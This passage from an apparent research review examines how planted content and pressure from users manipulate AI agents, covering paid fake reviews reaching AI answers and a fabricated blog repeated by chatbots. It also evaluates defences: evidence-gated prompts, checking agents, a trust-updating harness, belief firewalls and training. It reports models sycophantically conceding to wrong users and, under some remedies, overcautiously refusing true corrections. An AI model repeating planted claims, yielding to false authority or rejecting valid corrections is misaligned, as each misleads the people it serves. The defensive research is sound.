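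In China, an exposé on 15 March 2026 described businesses that used fabricated reviews and invented experts to influence AI answers. A nonexistent smart wristband had reached AI recommendation lists. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the trade had continued under more respectable names. Liu and colleagues bought one such service for $14 to promote a research method they had made up. Within an hour of the posts going online, an AI search service was citing one of them and repeating its false details. A single purchase can't show how often these services succeed, and much of what they promote may be true.

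The political evidence is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 *Wired* report that chatbots were spreading sanctioned Russian propaganda, but it is less clear that anyone had planted the material for chatbots to find. Guerra and colleagues cite a study by Alyukov and colleagues that connected the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to gaps in reliable coverage rather than to a large volume of disinformation. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that organised groups, targeting AI systems more than voters, once got the claim that President Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

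The best-known case was a demonstration using a BBC journalist's blog post, which contained invented facts praising the journalist's skill at eating hot dogs. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claims. Futurism reports that the chatbots were doing so within 24 hours, although Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

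Together with the experiments, these cases are strong evidence that planted content can reach AI answers, and good evidence that people pay to put it there. The evidence of actual harm is much weaker. The closest any of these cases comes to a documented loss is the Beijing newspaper's mention of fake reviews that influenced people's choice of coffee machine. The experiments recorded what AI systems wrote, but not what users did next. Most of the cases also involve chatbots answering a single question, so we can learn little from them about agents that work for days and act on what they read.

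The small number of known victims is only weak evidence that manipulation is harmless. A manager who buys a worse pump because of a planted review may never find out that a better one was available. Liu and colleagues point out that the citation gives only the page's address, so she can't tell from it whether somebody paid for the page.

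## Making agents more vigilant

A remedy makes an agent more vigilant only if the agent gets better at telling true claims from false ones, which in the pressure tests means a higher d′. If only c rises, the agent has become more stubborn. Stubbornness can still be useful where wrong concessions do great harm.

### Telling the agent to demand evidence

Basta and colleagues wrote a system prompt for what they call evidence-gated revision. If a user only insists, claims expertise or says that others agree, the prompt tells the agent to re-check its answer and keep it if the re-check supports it. If the user gives a specific argument or fact, the agent should use it to rework the problem. If the user disagrees without giving a reason, the agent should ask for one. The exception is facts about users' own situations that only they could know, which the agent should accept.

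The researchers replayed the same conversations on three models with this prompt, with a plain prompt, and with a one-line warning not to simply agree with the user. The table shows the results when users claimed authority. F is again the concession rate when the user is wrong, and H is the rate when the user is right. The last column assumes half the challenges are correct.

| | Prompt | F | H | d′ | Errors in 100 challenges |
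|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 0.97 | 0.99 | – | 49 |
| | Warning | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 41 |
| | Evidence-gated | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Plain | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.75 | 23 |
| | Warning | 0.04 | 0.49 | 1.68 | 28 |
| | Evidence-gated | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.86 | 34 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Plain | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 37 |
| | Warning | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 40 |
| | Evidence-gated | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 46 |

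Llama's first column alone overstates the benefit of evidence-gated revision. Llama also stopped accepting most true corrections, and its d′ was no higher than with the one-line warning. It made fewer errors overall only because it had initially conceded to nearly everyone. If 80% of the users had been right, its errors would have risen from 21 to 52 in 100.

GPT-6 Luna already discriminated well, so the prompt prevented far more good corrections than bad concessions. The small rise in its d′ is well within chance, and its d′ fell from 1.64 to 1.27 under plain disagreement. With the prompt, Ministral 3B conceded to more wrong users. The prompt relies on the agent's re-check, which a model this small may often get wrong too.

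Evidence-gated revision clearly beat the warning only when users cited textbooks to Llama. The rate at which Llama conceded to users who were wrong fell from 0.96 to 0.70, while the rate for users who were right stayed near 0.97. The wrong users all cited invented textbooks, so the prompt may have led Llama to notice unfamiliar titles, and it might not help against a mistaken user who names a real book.

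The test may also exaggerate the prompt's drawbacks. The prompt tells the agent to ask for reasons, but the scripted user never answered, so an agent that would have accepted a good explanation never got one. The purchasing manager's agent can't work out for itself whether her claim about the second line is true, and the claim concerns a supplier's factory, which isn't quite "her own situation". A developer would need to add an instruction for first-hand reports, such as to look for a document that would confirm what the user saw.

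### Checking claims during and after research

Zhu and colleagues tested two defenses against the false documents in MisKnow-Agent. For the first, they added a verification prompt to the research question, instructing the agent to treat whatever it retrieves as unverified and to base conclusions only on a primary source or on reliable sources that don't appear to repeat one another. They also told the agent to qualify or leave out any claim with weaker support.

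Second, another agent running on the same model checks the finished report. This agent lists the important claims, searches for evidence on each, and keeps those it finds support for. It corrects any that the evidence contradicts and qualifies or removes the rest.

The researchers ran both remedies on DeerFlow with three models. Without either, the models adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports. The prompt lowered this range to 37–57%, the final check to 20–58%, and the two together to 15–62%. The combination worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. But Intern-S1-Pro adopted the false conclusion in 62% of reports with both remedies, compared with 57% with only the prompt and 58% with only the check. With 100 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the second remedy helped this model.

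One likely reason is that the checking agent searched the same pool of pages, including the planted ones. If it searches for the words of a false claim, it may find the document the claim came from and count it as support. A better check would exclude the pages the report already relies on and look for a record that would have to mention the claim if it were true. In the pump case, the checking agent should open the company filing, since another search for "output doubled" will probably return the market report.

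Since MisKnow-Agent has no matching set of true documents, these results don't show whether agents got better at telling true documents from false ones. Both remedies instruct the agent to hedge or drop what it can't confirm, so it could also drop true findings that have only one source, as new findings often do.

### Rating advice before following it

An agent may skip a check that its prompt tells it to make, but a harness can enforce the check. The choice of harness mattered little in Ríos-García and colleagues' study of scientific reasoning, but neither harness in that study was designed to enforce such checks. Robinson and colleagues' vigilance harness is designed to do so, and it keeps the adviser's argument away from the part of the system that makes the decision.

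For each decision, the harness calls the model three times in separate conversations. In one, the model reads the advice and names the recommended action. In another, it rates that action from −1 to +1 without seeing the advice. In the third, it chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

The harness then updates its trust in the adviser, λ, which runs from 0 to 1. If v is the rating, it treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of seeing such a rating from a helpful adviser, and the remainder as the probability for a harmful one. Bayes' rule gives:

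P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

The harness moves only part of the way towards P, by an amount that depends on a step size, α, and on how strong the rating is:

New λ = λ + α|v|(P − λ)

If the adviser's action differs from the agent's own, the agent follows the adviser only when the new λ is greater than the agent's self-reliance, τ. Robinson and colleagues set τ to an estimate of how often the model succeeds without advice.

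Suppose trust starts at 0.5, self-reliance is 0.7, the step size is 0.5, and the model rates the advised action −0.5. Then P is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.25, and the new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375. Trust is below self-reliance, so the agent keeps its own plan.

With a harmful adviser, the harness raised the average success rate by 36.4 percentage points, from 31% to 67%. With a helpful one, it lowered the rate by 17.2 points, from 91% to 74%. A warning that the advice might be manipulative raised the rate by 18.1 points with a harmful adviser and lowered it by 15.6 with a helpful one. The harness therefore gave twice the protection against harmful advisers, with a similar loss when the adviser was helpful.

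But agents with no adviser succeeded 71% of the time, so the harness nearly made the adviser irrelevant. On these averages, using the harness would beat both trusting every adviser and ignoring every adviser only if 61% to 68% of advisers were helpful.

### How much self-reliance to set

The harness's settings explain most of this stubbornness. When trust starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.5, trust after one decision is 0.5 + v²/4 for a positive rating and 0.5 − v²/4 for a negative one, so it stays between 0.25 and 0.75. With a self-reliance of 0.7, the agent follows its first piece of advice only if it rates the action above 0.89. With a rating of 0.8, Bayes' rule alone would raise trust to 0.9, but the partial step raises it only to 0.66.

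This matters in Online Commerce and Code Merging, where the agent makes only one decision per task. If trust starts afresh each time, a self-reliance of 0.2 should make the agent follow every adviser, and 0.8 should make it follow none. At 0.5, it should follow advice exactly when the rating is positive. Robinson and colleagues' results fit these predictions. At 0.2, the agents succeeded on none of these tasks with a harmful adviser and on all of them with a helpful one. At 0.8, they scored close to what they did without an adviser.

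The table gives average success rates on the two tasks. The last column assumes that half of the advisers are helpful.

| | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with no remedy | 31% | 95% | 63% |
| No adviser | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Warning prompt | 46% | 82% | 64% |
| Harness, self-reliance set to the model's own success rate | 65% | 78% | 71% |
| Harness, self-reliance 0.5 | 57% | 97% | 77% |

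With a self-reliance of 0.5, the harness improved discrimination on these tasks. It protected agents from much of the harmful advice without reducing the benefit of helpful advice. But there were only 20 tasks, and 0.5 stands out partly because we singled it out after seeing the results, so a developer should test the setting on new tasks before relying on it.

The harness failed in Web Navigation, where agents with a self-reliance of 0.5 succeeded 46% of the time with a harmful adviser and only 33% with a helpful one. Models there rated even the right links near zero on average, which gave the harness little useful information, but this doesn't explain why the agents did so much worse than they did alone. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, models rated bad moves too favourably, and the warning prompt worked better than the harness. The harness also uses more output tokens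 than the prompt, so the researchers suggest that the prompt may suit expensive models or low-risk tasks.

Another limitation is that hiding the argument from the rating call excludes good arguments as well as bad ones. This works for choosing between pieces of code, where the agent can inspect everything that matters, but not for the manager's correction, because the reason to believe her is her visit to the factory, which the rating call would leave out. The harness also doesn't use later results to correct its trust, so an agent that misjudges good advice will trust an accurate adviser less each time, as in the bootstrapping problem with the models of source reliability.

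### Limiting beliefs to their evidence

Other systems control what an agent may store as a belief. The simplest ones record what each conclusion depends on, as in the test with revoked signing keys.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a fuller record that stores each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and a score for how open it is to manipulation. When a message would change a belief, a component called the Cognitive Firewall compares the size of the change with the evidence behind it. It limits or blocks large changes caused more by the message's wording than by evidence.

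One of its checks is to ask whether a neutral paraphrase would cause the same change. Suppose the pump firm's representative says bold buyers order before the filing comes out. The neutral paraphrase is that some buyers order early, which gives the agent no information about the second line.

A developer could calculate the limit with the earlier model of source reliability. If the unfamiliar website's report justifies a belief of 0.25 but the model writes 0.9 in its notes, the harness can lower the figure to 0.25. Li and colleagues also give agreement among agents less weight if the agents share a source, have little evidence, seem to be coordinating or all belong to one group.

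They also built a prototype firewall. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a judge model rated 68% of a model's responses unsafe without the firewall and 8% unsafe with it. The firewall wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. On 400 attacks through tools and memory, it reduced the use of attack tools from 6.5% to zero and allowed every safe tool.

The false-blocking figures are useful because they count the opposite error, where harmless cases get blocked. But these tests score unsafe responses and tool choices, so they don't show whether the agent's beliefs became more accurate. Harmless cases may also be easy to tell from attacks, whereas a true correction can use exactly the same words as a false one. The paper's simulations of persuasion and betrayal assume how beliefs respond to messages, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

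A system can also let an agent hold a belief without letting it act on that belief. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to rules that an agent learns about its surroundings, each in the form "under condition C, action A leads to result Y". A new rule can prompt an experiment, but it can't guide a plan until it has passed enough independent tests, in different episodes and with different objects. The event that suggested the rule is never enough by itself. The agent's later successes from using a rule don't count as new support for it.

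When counterexamples to a rule appear, the system first narrows the rule to the conditions where the evidence still supports it. If too little support remains, the system suspends the rule but keeps the evidence, so that later tests can restore the rule.

On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 66% of the time with EvoBelief and 43% with a version in which learned rules couldn't guide predictions or plans. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 76% and 45%. Learned rules therefore helped both models. Measuring how much the demand for independent evidence contributed would require comparing EvoBelief with a version that trusts each rule immediately.

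Wang and colleagues tested beliefs about how an environment works, which an agent can check by experiment. Applying the idea to other people's claims would be new but natural. The pump agent could store the March figure as "from one market report" and then search for the filing. It would use the figure to set the delivery date only if the filing, or a second source with its own information, confirmed it.

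### Training

Training changes the model itself, unlike prompts and harnesses. In 2024, Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal introduced persuasion-balanced training, an early attempt to train both sides of vigilance together. They generated dialogues between models, then trained a model to accept persuasion that led to a right answer and resist persuasion that led to a wrong one. Training for only one of these made models worse at the other.

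Basta and colleagues criticise this study, among others, for reporting resistance and acceptance separately. But if both rates improve, they are enough to show that the model is discriminating better.

Bayesian teaching trains a model to update its beliefs by the right amount. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights over several rounds and infer the user's preferences from the user's earlier choices. They trained the models to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions, including early ones that were wrong because there was little evidence. This worked better than training on the correct answers, and the improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping.

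In all of those tasks, the agent infers what a user wants from choices that reflect it. An agent could learn from them how far to update, but it would still have to judge whether a market report or a sales representative is truthful. Training on invented sources with known reliability, as in the earlier worked examples, would match that problem more closely.

Gains from training can be narrow, as fine-tuning on retractions shows. Park and colleagues trained five small models on cases where a user withdraws a piece of evidence. The answer should change in half of the cases and stay the same in the other half. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. Its last two columns are for models trained only on the candidate-selection task and tested on the others.

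| | Trained on the same task: should stay | Should change | Trained on candidate selection: should stay | Should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | +44.5 | +9.2 | – | – |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

On the task they were trained on, the models got better at both keeping and changing their answers when they should, so training didn't just make them change answers less often. Qwen3 14B's score, for example, rose from 17% to nearly 100% on cases where it should keep its answer, and stayed at 100% on cases where it should change it. Telling models to judge from the remaining evidence had raised scores by only a few points.

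Little of this carried over to other tasks. On FOLIO, Gemma 3 4B gained 23 points on cases where the answer should stay the same and lost 12 on cases where it should change, so much of its apparent progress came from keeping its answers more often. The selection task may be too easy to master by a shortcut, because the user always withdraws a candidate's priority and the right answer is then always the candidate with the highest score. A model can learn to pick that candidate without learning anything about withdrawn evidence. Training cases should vary what the user withdraws, and sometimes the withdrawn fact should make no difference to the answer.

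### Choosing a remedy

Choosing how to make an agent more vigilant should start with a test on the agent's own work, using both true and false claims. If the agent often concedes to users who are wrong but has a good d′ (a measure of how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones), it needs a higher threshold for accepting claims. If d′ is low, it needs better information or better judgement.

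| What the test shows | Remedy to try first | Main cost | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent discriminates well but concedes too readily | Warning or evidence-gated prompt | Lost corrections | Acceptance of true corrections |
| A reliable record could settle the question | A tool for looking it up | Building the tool, and some delay | Cases where the record is missing or out of date |
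| The agent rates actions well but follows bad advice | Vigilance harness | Three model calls per decision | Success with helpful advisers |
| Unsupported or outdated claims return from memory | Provenance records and limits on updates | Engineering, and complete records | True claims that the system blocks |
| The agent discriminates poorly on one recurring task | Fine-tuning on balanced cases | Training data and access to the model's weights | Performance on a different task |

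If a reliable record exists, giving the agent a tool to look it up is usually the best first step, because it can reduce both kinds of error. Kwon's agents made good decisions again once they could consult a directory. If a mistake would be dangerous, the harness should also block the action until the record shows that it is allowed, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Where no such record exists, the developer has to decide which error is worse. For GPT-6 Luna under claimed authority, the evidence-gated revision prompt prevented 6 concessions per 100 users who were wrong, but it also made the model refuse 29 more corrections per 100 users who were right. If half the users are right, the prompt is worth using only if a wrong concession does at least about five times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If 90% are right, a wrong concession has to do about 43 times as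 much harm.

In the pump case, the manager is usually right about what she has seen, so a prompt that made her agent more stubborn would probably do more harm than good. The agent needs notes that link the delivery date to the market report, and a rule that one unconfirmed page can't set the date. When she says the second line never opened, the agent should mark the March figure as disputed and open the company filing. If the filing lists one line, the agent should drop the figure and recalculate the date. If it lists two, the agent should ask her which factory she visited.
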